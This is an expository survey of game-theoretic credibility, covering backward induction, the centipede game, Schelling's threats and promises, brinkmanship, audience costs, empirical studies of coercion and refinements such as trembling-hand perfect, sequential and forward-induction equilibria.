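3. Acting rationally at a decision point means choosing whatever is best from that point on.

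Given these, backward induction starts with the last player to move, who will choose the ending that is best for them. The player before them knows this and chooses accordingly, and so on back to the first move. Van Damme calls the underlying assumption "persistent" rationality and points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern already considered it very strong in 1944.

In the entry game, subgame perfection only requires the entrant to believe that the incumbent will act rationally after entry. Longer games require much more, above all that players keep believing in one another's rationality after seeing a move that, according to the theory, no rational player would make.

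### The centipede game

Robert Rosenthal's centipede game, from the early 1980s, puts this demand under the most strain. Ann and Bob take turns. Whoever has the move can stop the game or let it continue. These are the payoffs for a game with six moves, in the version used by Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*:

| Where the game stops | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 (Ann) | 2 | 1 |
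| Move 2 (Bob) | 1 | 4 |
| Move 3 (Ann) | 4 | 3 |
| Move 4 (Bob) | 3 | 6 |
| Move 5 (Ann) | 6 | 5 |
| Move 6 (Bob) | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

At move 6 Bob prefers 8 to 7, so he stops. At move 5 Ann would therefore get 5 by continuing and 6 by stopping, so she stops. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so Ann stops at her first move. She gets 2 and Bob gets 1, although both would have got at least 7 if nobody had stopped.

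Now suppose that Ann continues at move 1. By backward induction, Bob should stop, because Ann, being rational, will stop at move 3. But by the same reasoning, a rational Ann would have stopped at move 1, so Bob may conclude that she could well continue again. Stopping gives him 4, while continuing gives him 3 if she stops at move 3 and at least 6 if she doesn't. He therefore does better on average by continuing if he thinks the chance of her continuing is above one third. If Ann expects Bob to reason this way, her move may have been rational. Stopping would have given her 2, while continuing gives her 1 if Bob stops and at least 4 if he continues, so continuing is better on average if the probability that he continues is above one third.

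Ken Binmore and Philip Reny made this objection in different forms. According to van Damme's summary, Reny argued that common knowledge of rationality can't hold throughout such a game, because once a player has shown itself to be irrational, nobody can still know that it is rational. Binmore argued that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies after someone had departed from the expected path. *Rationality and backward induction* (Binmore 1997) adds that how they should respond depends on context that the formal models leave out. Bob's best move depends on whether Ann slipped, misunderstood the rules or is trying to lead him on, and he can't tell which from the game tree.

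Robert Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), which proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play reaches the backward-induction outcome. The theorem concerns what players know at the start, and it assumes that they would act rationally even at points they know play will not reach. Critics attacked that assumption, and Aumann responded in 1998 by showing that the result holds in the centipede game without it, if the players commonly know at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the points actually reached.

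The proof starts from the last move that play could reach under this assumption. Suppose it were move 5. Then Bob, at move 4, would know that Ann would stop at move 5 and leave him with a payoff of 5. He could get 6 by stopping at move 4, so continuing would be irrational, and play could not have reached move 5. The same argument rules out every move except the first. It doesn't depend on what anyone would do after an irrational move.

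Aumann's theorem and Binmore's objection can both be right, because the theorem describes how the game goes if rationality is common knowledge at the start, while the objection concerns what Bob should think if Ann continues anyway. Bob's reasoning in that case is important for the study of threats, because a threat is a plan for a situation that the players hope to avoid.

Hillas and Kohlberg offer a partial defence. Some moves are mistakes however the other players respond, such as passing up a payoff of 3 to continue into a part of the game where the player can get at most 2. Whether other moves are mistakes depends on the response. For these, Hillas and Kohlberg suggest assuming that the player who made the move was rational and working out what follows. If every sensible continuation would have made the move worthwhile, it was not evidence of irrationality, and the equilibrium that ruled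 it out must be rejected.

The empty threat in the entry game fails this test. If a rational entrant enters, the incumbent's only sensible reply is to accommodate, which makes entry worth 1, so entering was not a mistake. Entry also gives no reason to doubt the incumbent's rationality, since the incumbent hasn't moved yet. The centipede objection therefore weakens long chains of reasoning about players who have already surprised each other, but it does not make the threat to fight credible. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, work by Reny and others shows that dropping the assumption of rationality after every surprise leaves few restrictions beyond those of Nash equilibrium, so most empty threats would return.

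### Can it be rational to carry out a threat?

Subgame perfection describes a player who re-optimizes at each decision point, choosing what is best from there on regardless of earlier statements or plans. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires this.

David Gauthier (1984), in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, argued that if it is rational to adopt a plan to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out. Suppose an incumbent can sincerely plan to fight, the entrant can recognize this, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the entrant comes in anyway. The incumbent's average payoff from the plan is 1.7, compared with 1 if the entrant expects accommodation. For Gauthier, the incumbent accepted the risk of a price war when it adopted the plan, and fighting the occasional war is part of the best policy that was available.

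Edward McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defended a similar view, which he called resolute choice. He contrasted it with sophisticated choice, in which people predict what they will later want and choose only plans that they expect to follow. A resolute incumbent simply decides to fight, without paying for the bond that a sophisticated one would need to make itself fight. McClennen argued on practical grounds that resolute people do better by their own standards, so it is odd to call them irrational.

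Applying this to threats is a problem because an agent has to carry out a threat only after it has failed. Once the entrant is in, fighting can't bring back the monopoly, and the incumbent gets −1 if it fights and 1 if it doesn't. Gauthier came to accept part of this criticism. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. The incumbent's threat fails this test because fighting gives it −1, and it would have had 1 if it had never made the threat.

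Promises can pass the same test. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, and each gains 3 from being helped and loses 1 by helping. The farmer who is helped first ends up with 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it. Without the promise, that farmer would have received no help and ended up with 0. On Gauthier's later view, it is rational to keep the promise, but a farmer who re-optimizes would break it.

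In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considered a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill innocent people and achieve nothing. He argued that it might be right to have this intention even though acting on it would be wrong. But a rational agent who sees decisive reasons against retaliating can't sincerely intend to do it just because the intention would be useful. They would first have to deliberately corrupt their own values.

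Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) removes the moral element. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will be paid before the time comes to drink, and you can keep the money even if you don't drink. Kavka thought you would probably fail to get the money, because you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and people can't intend to do what they know they will have no reason to do. Gauthier and McClennen would reply that a person who can settle on a plan and stick to it will get the million, then drink the toxin and be ill for a day.

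David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, judged the intention to retaliate separately from the act. Forming the intention may be right because of its effects, even if retaliating may still be wrong. Gauthier's original argument required the value of the intention to carry over to the act, and Lewis denied that it does. He also doubted that real nuclear deterrence depended on such an intention. An enemy who can see the missiles can't be sure that nobody will launch them, whatever their owners privately intend, and that doubt may be enough to deter.

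Kavka's and Lewis's arguments do not undermine backward induction for agents who choose at each point what is best from then on. Gauthier and McClennen describe agents who instead carry out their earlier plans, and game theory can include such agents by changing the tree. If an incumbent would fight after entry because it had planned to, the analyst should either delete its option to accommodate or lower its payoff from accommodating to reflect how much it dislikes abandoning a plan. As with the bond, this disposition helps the incumbent only if the entrant can recognize it.

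## Threats and promises, deterrence and compellence

A homeowner who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is describing what she would do anyway. If she says she will shoot him, he has some reason to doubt it, because shooting him would ruin her own life too. In everyday English, both statements are threats. Schelling, who uses this example, calls the first a warning and keeps "threat" for the second. They differ in whether the speaker would want to act once the other person had ignored the statement.

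Offers of benefits divide in the same way:

| What the speaker says they will do | The speaker would want to do it when the time came | The speaker would rather not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the listener | Warning | Threat |
| Benefit the listener | Assurance | Promise |

A warning or an assurance gives the listener information about the speaker's existing incentives. Van Rooij and Franke (2012) point out in *Promises and Threats with Conditionals and Disjunctions* that it can influence the listener as much as a threat or a promise does, but involves no commitment. A threat or a promise does need a commitment, which Klein and O'Flaherty (1993) modeled in *A game-theoretic rendering of promises and threats* as cutting branches off the game tree.

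Unlike the buyer's bet in Schelling's house example, which fixed an action in advance, a threat fixes how a player will react to the other side's move. It is therefore useful only to a player who moves second or can make the other side move first.

### A threat and a promise in numbers

Schiller's *Is that a threat?* gives the example of someone who says they will go home if a friend buys tickets to the wrong film. The payoffs in one of Schelling's tables fit this case. The friend chooses which film to buy tickets for, and then the speaker stays or goes home. The friend's payoff is listed first.

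| | Friend stays | Friend goes home |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer picks own favourite | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer picks friend's favourite | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without a commitment, the friend would stay whatever the film, so the buyer would pick their own favourite. If the friend could commit to going home after that choice, the buyer would get 0 from picking their own favourite and 1 from picking the friend's, so they would pick the friend's. The friend would then get 2 instead of 1 and would not have to go home.

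Suppose the friend hates the buyer's film so much that staying for it would be worth −1. The same words are now a warning, and the friend needs only to be believed. Since listeners can't see payoffs, people can pass off threats as warnings. In another of Schiller's examples, a parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema tells a child that if they go, there might be no time for ice cream.

The threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the friend more than the buyer. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had suggested in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions* that a plausible threat must hurt the threatened party more, but Schelling disagreed. Suppose the friend's payoff were 8 instead of 1 from watching the buyer's film, and 9 from watching their own favourite. Going home would then hurt the friend far more than the buyer, but the buyer would still be choosing between 0 and 1. However,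 the penalty needed to make the threat binding would rise from just over 1 to just over 8, and the friend may have no way to arrange one that large.

A loan shows how a promise works. A borrower can turn 10 into 13 and offers to repay 11. The lender's payoff comes first.

| | Borrower repays | Borrower keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Lender lends | 1, 2 | −10, 13 |
| Lender refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

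Once the borrower has the money, keeping it is worth 13 and repaying is worth 2. The lender foresees this and refuses to lend, so both get nothing. If a court would make a defaulting borrower pay more than 11, repaying becomes the borrower's best choice and both sides gain from the loan. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling explains this right as the power to make a promise, without which nobody would lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it.

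Some economists have proposed that emotions can make commitments binding, as a court or a bond can. In the version associated with Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, anger makes people carry out threats that calm people would drop, and affection makes them keep promises. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe an online test in which one player proposed how to split a dollar after seeing a message and a short video, supposedly from the player who could reject the offer. The person in the video was a trained actress. Proposers offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral when she demanded 70 percent, but her expression made no difference when she demanded half, which people expect responders to insist on anyway. The result fits the idea that anger makes a doubtful threat more believable, but it doesn't show whether angry people carry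 out such threats more often.

### Who pays, and when

Someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise has to keep it if it works. The friend whose threat to go home succeeds sees the film they wanted, while the borrower whose promise succeeds has to hand over 11. Suppose carrying out either a threat or a promise would lower its maker's payoff by 10, and each works nine times in ten. The average loss is then 1 for the threat and 9 for the promise.

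A promise should be no larger than necessary, because it has to be kept if it works. If the lender would accept 11, promising 12 wastes 1. Threatening twice the harm needed wastes nothing as long as the threat works, since nobody carries it out. Schelling concluded that a threat is too large only if it is too large to be believed. He later qualified this, because threats sometimes fail for reasons their makers can't foresee, and larger ones may also take more resources to prepare.

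A threat also has to leave the target better off complying. Schelling notes that a government cannot bring spies out of hiding just by vowing to hunt them relentlessly. It must also offer immunity to those who come forward. One of his tables, with the spy's payoff first, can represent the problem:

| | Government is lenient | Government is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Spy stays hidden | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Spy comes forward | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |

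Without commitments, the government would make only an ordinary search for a hidden spy, because a relentless one costs too much, and it would prosecute a spy who confessed. The spy therefore hides and gets 5, while the government gets 2. If the government commits only to the relentless search, the spy gets 1 by hiding and 0 by confessing, so the spy still hides and the threat lowers the government's payoff to 1. If the government also commits to immunity, the spy gets 4 by confessing and does so, and the government gets 4.

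Listeners usually infer from a threat that complying will keep them safe. Van Rooij and Franke argue that people hear "if you don't give me your wallet, I will hurt you" this way because otherwise the threat gives them no reason to hand it over. Whether they should believe the implied message depends on the speaker. A robber who has the wallet may have nothing to gain from violence, in which case the message is an assurance. A kidnapper who fears identification has something to gain, so the victim needs a promise. The victim may also be desperate to promise silence, but the two may find no way to make that promise binding.

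Shavell and Spier's *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) studies demands for money by a threatener who cannot commit to punishing refusal or to sparing a victim who pays. The demand fails if carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off. If the threatener would benefit from carrying it out, success depends on whether they can repeat the threat after being paid.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not overwhelm them if AI gave it a decisive military advantage. The United States could provide evidence that it would not want to attack, which would be an assurance. Or it could change its incentives or remove its ability to attack, which would amount to a binding promise.

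### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats are too terrible for anyone to carry out deliberately. A passenger who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" will probably not persuade the rower. Schelling suggests that the passenger start rocking the boat instead. The rocking might capsize the boat without the passenger ever deciding to drown, and the rower can make it stop by rowing. Brinkmanship means deliberately creating this kind of shared risk.

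Let g be the target's gain from defying a threat, H the harm from a disaster and q the probability that defiance causes one. The target does better by complying if

qH > g.

With g = 5 and H = 100, any risk above 5 percent is enough. If the disaster also wipes out the gain, the target receives g only with probability 1 − q, and the threshold falls to g/(g + H), or about 4.8 percent. Schelling's model has this second form.

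Suppose that the threatener gains 8 if the target backs down, and that a disaster would leave the threatener 100 worse off than giving way. Once the target has defied it, causing a certain disaster would mean losing 100 over a stake of 8, so the target need not believe it would do so. A 6 percent risk of disaster gives the threatener an average loss of only 6, which it would accept for a concession worth 8. That risk is also enough to move the target, which would be risking an average loss of 6 to keep 5. Any risk between 5 and 8 percent would work in this example.

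The risk must be partly outside the threatener's control. A government that says it *may* go to war has admitted that it will choose later, and the target can guess that it will choose peace. In a crisis, however, forces on alert may misread a radar signal, or a local commander may panic. Schelling argued that limited wars deter partly because neither side can be sure of preventing a general war, which neither wants, once fighting has started. He compared American troops in Europe to a series of trip wires, each of which might set off a wider war, with the odds rising as an invader advanced. If a state defies such a threat and no war follows, it has not shown that the threat was a bluff, since the risk may have been real.

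Even a player who could bind itself to certain disaster might prefer to threaten the smaller risk. Suppose the threat has a one-in-ten chance of failing whatever its size, perhaps because the message does not arrive. With the same payoffs, a threat of certain disaster is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100, or −2.8, compared with giving way. A threat of a 6 percent risk of disaster is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 6, or 6.6. The calculation assumes that the larger threat is no more likely to succeed. If some targets would resist a 6 percent risk but yield to a larger one, the best threat would be somewhere between 6 percent and certainty.

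The other side can also wait for the threatener to back down. Schelling acknowledged that starting a risky process doesn't guarantee a win if the player who started it can also stop it. Each side may then expect the other to give way next week, and the risk accumulates while both wait. If the risk of disaster is 6 percent a week, the chance of disaster within ten weeks is about 46 percent. *AI Arms and Influence (2026)* examines how language models handle such contests in simulated nuclear crises.

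### Deterrence and compellence

Threats meant to keep an opponent from acting differ in practice from threats meant to make it act. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling named the second kind compellence and included threats meant to make an opponent stop something it has already begun. He had described the contrast earlier, in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Burning the bridges behind you may be enough to stop an enemy's advance, but to make the enemy retreat, you have to be committed to moving forward, for example by setting fire to the grass behind you when the wind is blowing towards the enemy.

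A state that wants to deter can prepare and leave the next move to its opponent, but a state that wants to compel usually has to start something that will stop only when the opponent complies. Compellent threats therefore often begin with the punishment itself. Schelling notes that landlords remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them.

Compellence also needs a deadline. "If you ever cross this line, we will fight" can stand for decades, but "leave, or we will fight" means little until the target knows by when. If the deadline is too distant, the target can delay indefinitely, and if it is too close, the target can't comply in time. Deterrence is vulnerable to an opponent who advances in steps so small that none seems worth a war, a problem Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, illustrates with the Cold War division of Berlin. The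 opponent first sends military advisers, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order. Schelling's answer is to attach a small punishment to each step, just as someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should penalize each step he takes towards it.

Complying with a compellent threat is usually more humiliating than complying with a deterrent one, because everyone can see the target change course. A deterred government can say that it never planned to attack. Because that may be true, the threatener often can't tell whether deterrence has worked.

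The target of a compellent threat also needs more reassurance. A deterred state keeps what it already has, and the threatener's past conduct gives some idea of what to expect. A state that withdraws a mile doesn't know whether the threatener will demand a second. Schelling thought a promise to stop at one mile was hard to make credible in advance without a long record of keeping one's word.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both deterrence and compellence. The United States wanted to keep more Soviet weapons from reaching Cuba, and a naval blockade suited that aim because it left the Soviet Union to decide whether to run it. But a blockade could not by itself remove the missiles already on the island. To get them removed, the United States demanded a quick answer and signalled that it might attack. It also pledged publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw its own missiles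 from Turkey.

Slantchev generally advises deterring with threats and compelling with promises. Deterring an invasion with rewards would mean paying the potential invader every year, which might make it stronger. A reward for dismantling a weapons programme gives the other state a reason to volunteer evidence that it has done so, though that evidence may be false.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

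So far we have assumed that the target knows the threatener's payoffs. In a real crisis it usually doesn't, and a government with no intention of fighting can make the same threat as one that would fight. Slantchev (2014) points out that bluffing also hurts governments that are willing to fight, because they can't easily show that they aren't bluffing.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat more convincing. One is to tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down, as the incumbent does with its bond in the entry game. A public pledge to fight can have the same effect.

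A leader sinks costs by paying them at the outset, for example by mobilizing an army at a cost of 5. Since the money is gone whether the leader fights or backs down, spending it doesn't change which is better. But it can show the target how much the government values the disputed territory. If the territory is worth 10 to a determined government and 4 to an indifferent one, only the determined government would spend 5 to get it.

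Many real moves both sink a cost and change the mover's later incentives. In Dixit's model, the incumbent sinks the cost of its capacity, and the capacity also makes later production cheaper. Slantchev stresses in a book on military threats that moving an army is costly and also changes the distribution of power, which can make fighting more attractive.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs up front, because they bear no cost if the target gives way. But tying hands also makes war more likely, since a leader who has made retreat costly will fight if the target resists. The model also implies that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They back down only if they have sent neither, which is a much more clear-cut pattern than historians find.

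### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

A leader can tie their own hands with a speech only if somebody will punish them for breaking their word. Fearon argued in 1994 that voters do this, and that democratic leaders can therefore make more credible threats. Political scientists call the penalty an audience cost.

Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) used a survey experiment to test whether leaders lose public support when they make a threat and don't carry it out. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to push back the invaders and then did nothing. About 49 percent disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33 percent for the one who stayed out. Because respondents were randomly assigned to a version,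 differences in the kind of crisis or president are unlikely to explain the 16-point gap.

It is less clear what respondents were punishing. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that the comparison mixes dislike of inconsistency with dislike of threatening force. Only the dislike of inconsistency helps a leader commit to fighting. Disapproval in a survey may also deter a leader less than the prospect of an unpopular war.

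Historical studies have given audience cost theory less support. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), found that leaders usually avoid unambiguous threats so that they can change course later, and that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches what leaders said earlier. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined a series of great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs decided them. Voters can punish leaders for broken threats, but leaders seem reluctant to use this to commit themselves.

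### How often do threats work?

Todd Sechser's dataset of militarized compellent threats, published in 2011, contains 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. In about 41 percent of these episodes, the target eventually met all the demands. Alexander Downes and Sechser used the data in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) and found that democracies' threats were no more successful than other states'. They argued that earlier studies had found an advantage for democracies partly because those studies included many disputes in which nobody had made a coercive threat.

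In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann then asked whether nuclear weapons help states compel others. Their stricter definition of success excluded cases where the target gave in only after substantial fighting. By that measure, threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time and threats from other states about 32 percent. They concluded that nuclear weapons give no clear advantage in compellence, not that they are a handicap. A nuclear attack would have serious consequences for the attacker, and nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing disputed territory.

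Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He found that in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, the side with the larger arsenal achieved its aims in 54 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the other side. He tested whether a larger arsenal helps, not whether having one at all does, and he counted the defence of the status quo as well as attempts to change it. He studied only about twenty crises, so judging the winner differently in a few of them could change the results a good deal.

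All these rates depend on which disputes produce a recorded threat. Suppose a powerful state wants concessions in 100 disputes. In 50 of them, everyone can see that it would fight, and the other side gives way before the state issues an ultimatum. In the other 50, the target doubts that the state would fight, the state threatens force, and 15 targets comply. The recorded success rate is 30 percent, although the state got what it wanted in 65 disputes. The bias can also inflate the rate. A cautious state that makes threats only to back demands its targets hardly mind meeting will have a high success rate, but that is weak evidence of what its threats could achieve over something important.

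Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for such selection and still found no nuclear advantage, but adjustments like this rely on assumptions about unrecorded disputes. The problem is worse for deterrence because its successes often leave no event to record. Fearon pointed out that states that challenge a visibly determined defender tend to be unusually determined themselves. A defender's threats may therefore fail often in recorded crises even if they prevent most crises from starting.

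Kenneth Schultz argued in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that audience costs are hard to find in historical cases. If breaking a public threat would be ruinous, leaders will avoid making threats they might have to break, so the broken threats that historians can study will mostly be ones that leaders could break with little harm to themselves.

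## Credibility when earlier moves are hidden

In the entry game, the incumbent sees the entrant's move before replying. Suppose instead that the entrant can build a small plant or a large one, and the incumbent knows that the entrant has entered but must set its price before learning which plant it built. A large plant earns the entrant more than a small one if the incumbent accommodates, but loses more in a price war. In each pair of payoffs, the entrant's comes first.

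| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant builds a small plant | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Entrant builds a large plant | 2, 0 | −2, −1 |

Once a rival has arrived, fighting gives the incumbent −1 and accommodating gives it 1 or 0, so the threat to fight is still not credible. Yet (stay out, fight) is now subgame perfect. Because the incumbent can't tell its two decision points apart, the only subgame is the whole game, where subgame perfection requires only a Nash equilibrium.

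The result also depends on how the analyst draws the tree. Suppose the entrant first decides whether to enter and then decides which plant to build. A subgame now starts as soon as it enters, and in that subgame the incumbent does better by accommodating, whichever plant the entrant builds. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the threat, although both firms have the same options and information as before. Van Damme uses a similar pair of games to show that an equilibrium can be subgame perfect in one tree but not in the other.

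### Allowing for small mistakes

Selten's solution, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, was to assume that players occasionally slip. At every information set, there is a small probability that the player loses control, in which case every available action has some chance of happening. Slips at different information sets are independent. Players know about the slips and plan as well as they can given the risk.

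When players can slip and make any available move by mistake, play can reach every part of the tree, so every plan matters. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of games with such slips as the probability of slips shrinks to zero. It has to be the limit for at least one pattern of slips, but not for all of them. Selten proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players never forget what they knew or did.

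In the example with two plants, suppose the entrant means to stay out but builds a small plant by mistake with probability ε₁ and a large one with probability ε₂. Planning to accommodate instead of fight raises the incumbent's average payoff by 2ε₁ + ε₂. This gain is positive however rare the mistakes are, so the incumbent never plans to fight. The entrant therefore builds the large plant, and the payoffs are (2, 0).

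Selten illustrated the idea with a three-player game called Selten's horse, after the shape of its tree. Ann moves first and gives the next move to Bob or Carol. If Bob gets it, he can end the game or pass the move to Carol. Carol chooses left or right without knowing whether Ann or Bob gave her the move. The payoffs are listed in the order Ann, Bob, Carol.

| | Carol goes left | Carol goes right |
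|---|---|---|
| Ann hands the move to Carol | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ann hands it to Bob, who passes it to Carol | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Ann hands it to Bob, who stops | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Ann gives the move to Carol, Carol goes left, and Bob plans to stop if he ever gets the move. Ann gets 3 and would get only 1 by giving the move to Bob. The equilibrium is subgame perfect because the game's only subgame is the whole game. But if Ann did give Bob the move, he would expect Carol to go left, so he would expect 4 from passing the move to Carol and only 1 from stopping.

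This flaw shows up if Ann sometimes gives Bob the move by accident, because his plan then affects his payoff. He does better by passing as long as Carol goes left more than a quarter of the time. Once Bob plans to pass, Ann prefers to give him the move, because she would get 4 instead of 3. The equilibrium is therefore not trembling-hand perfect.

In the equilibria that survive, Ann turns to Bob, Bob stops, and everyone gets 1, while Carol plans to go right at least three-quarters of the time. Carol moves only if somebody slips. Going right is her best plan if Bob is at least twice as likely as Ann to have given her the move, and some patterns of slips meet that condition. If Ann and Bob are equally likely to slip, then in the limit Carol goes left exactly a quarter of the time, which leaves Bob indifferent between stopping and passing.

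People do not settle on this equilibrium in the laboratory. In *Taming selten's horse with impulse response*, Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) had participants play the game repeatedly. In each round, participants chose how often to take each action over 100 automated plays. When participants changed partners over 50 rounds, 37 percent of plays ended with Ann handing the move to Carol and Carol going left, while 17 percent ended with Bob stopping. In groups that stayed together for a longer session, the figures were 73 and 10 percent.

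The plans of the people in Bob's role do not fit the equilibrium that Selten rejected, even though these outcomes seem to favour it. More than half of those plans had Bob stopping less than a third of the time, which is too rarely to support that equilibrium. Ann could often have earned more by turning to Bob. But if she had done so every time, Carol would have earned nothing by going left and would have switched to going right. Ann therefore had a reason to hold back when the game was repeated, which Selten's analysis of a single game leaves out.

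Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten's Horse*, also found that participants avoided the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. They argue that Selten demanded too much of Bob, because his plan to stop is not really an incredible threat. In their view, everyone knows that Bob passing and Carol going left is not an equilibrium, so there is no need to rule out Bob's plan to stop.

### Putting beliefs into the equilibrium

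David Kreps and Robert Wilson took a more direct approach in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982) by asking what a player believes when they reach an information set. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies s\* and beliefs μ, where μₕ(x) is the probability that the player at information set h assigns to being at point x. The strategies and beliefs must meet two conditions.

The first is sequential rationality. At every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy must be best from there on, given the beliefs and the other players' strategies:

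Σₓ μₕ(x) uᵢ(s\* | x) ≥ Σₓ μₕ(x) uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\* | x)

for every strategy sᵢ that player i could use instead.

The second condition is consistency. Wherever play can arrive under s\*, beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. Elsewhere Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so Kreps and Wilson considered sequences of strategies that give every action a positive probability and converge to s\*. The beliefs must be the limit of the probabilities calculated along one such sequence.

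Suppose the incumbent in the two-plant example believes that a new rival has built a small plant with probability μ. Its expected payoff is μ × 1 + (1 − μ) × 0 = μ from accommodating and −1 from fighting. Accommodating is better whatever the incumbent believes, so sequential rationality alone rules out the threat to fight. In the remaining equilibrium, the entrant builds the large plant. Consistency then requires μ = 0, and the incumbent accommodates for a payoff of 0.

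Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Trembling-hand perfection is stricter than sequential equilibrium because Selten required each plan to be best while slips are still possible, whereas Kreps and Wilson required this only in the limit, as the chance of a slip goes to zero. In Nash's example, where both players get 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise, both choosing the second action is a sequential equilibrium. It isn't trembling-hand perfect, because any chance of a slip by the other player makes the first action better.

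For almost all payoffs, perfect and sequential equilibrium select the same equilibria. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, extended this result to quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players guard against other people's mistakes but not their own. Economists can therefore usually work with beliefs, which are easier to discuss than sequences of mistakes.

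### What to believe after a surprise

The threat to fight failed because the incumbent did better by accommodating either plant. Suppose instead that accommodating a large plant would give the incumbent −2. Accommodating is now worth μ − 2(1 − μ), which is less than the −1 from fighting if μ, the probability the incumbent assigns to a small plant, is below one third. An incumbent that expects a large plant would fight, so the entrant stays out.

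This belief is consistent. If the entrant mistakenly builds a large plant with probability ε and a small one with probability ε², the incumbent becomes almost certain that the plant is large as ε shrinks. If the two probabilities were reversed, the incumbent would become almost certain that the plant is small and would accommodate. Whether the threat is credible now depends on which mistake is more likely, and neither definition specifies which one is.

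Roger Myerson proposed in 1978 that players make mistakes with larger losses far less often than mistakes with smaller losses. An entrant that expects a fight loses 1 by building a small plant and 2 by building a large one. Under Myerson's rule, the incumbent should expect the small plant and accommodate, so the threat fails again. The rule is plausible if people take more care to avoid larger losses, but it still treats every unexpected move as an error.

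Consistency has also drawn criticism. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a surprised player forms a new hypothesis about which strategies the others are using and derives beliefs from it. But Kreps and Garey Ramey showed in 1987 that in some games no equilibrium has beliefs that are both consistent and derived in this way.

Van Damme replies that the problem lies in the suggestion, not in consistency itself. Rational players could have considered the surprise before the game began. A player who now thinks the others are using different strategies should respond to those strategies, not to those in the original equilibrium. Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny later found another justification for consistency, based on how players judge relative probabilities.

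### Forward induction

Forward induction means interpreting a player's past moves, even surprising ones, where possible as parts of a strategy that was rational for the whole game. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed the idea in the 1980s.

Suppose Ann can work alone, which gives her 2 and Bob 0, or join Bob in a project. If she joins, each of them chooses format A or format B without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair.

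| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one subgame perfect equilibrium, Ann works alone because she and Bob would both choose B if she joined the project. This equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect and even satisfies Myerson's rule. If Ann joined, Bob would assume that she had done so by mistake and would still choose B as planned.

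But joining and then choosing B gives Ann at most 1, and she has just turned down a guaranteed 2. If she joined on purpose, she must intend to choose A. Bob should therefore choose A, which gives him 1 instead of 0. Ann can foresee this, so she joins and gets 3.

The argument works only if Ann's alternative is worth between 1 and 3. If working alone were worth 0.5, she might have joined hoping for the outcome worth 1, and Bob couldn't infer which format she had chosen. It also requires that the same person make both decisions. If Ann's manager decided whether she joined, and Ann decided on the format independently, Bob could infer nothing about the format from the fact that she joined.

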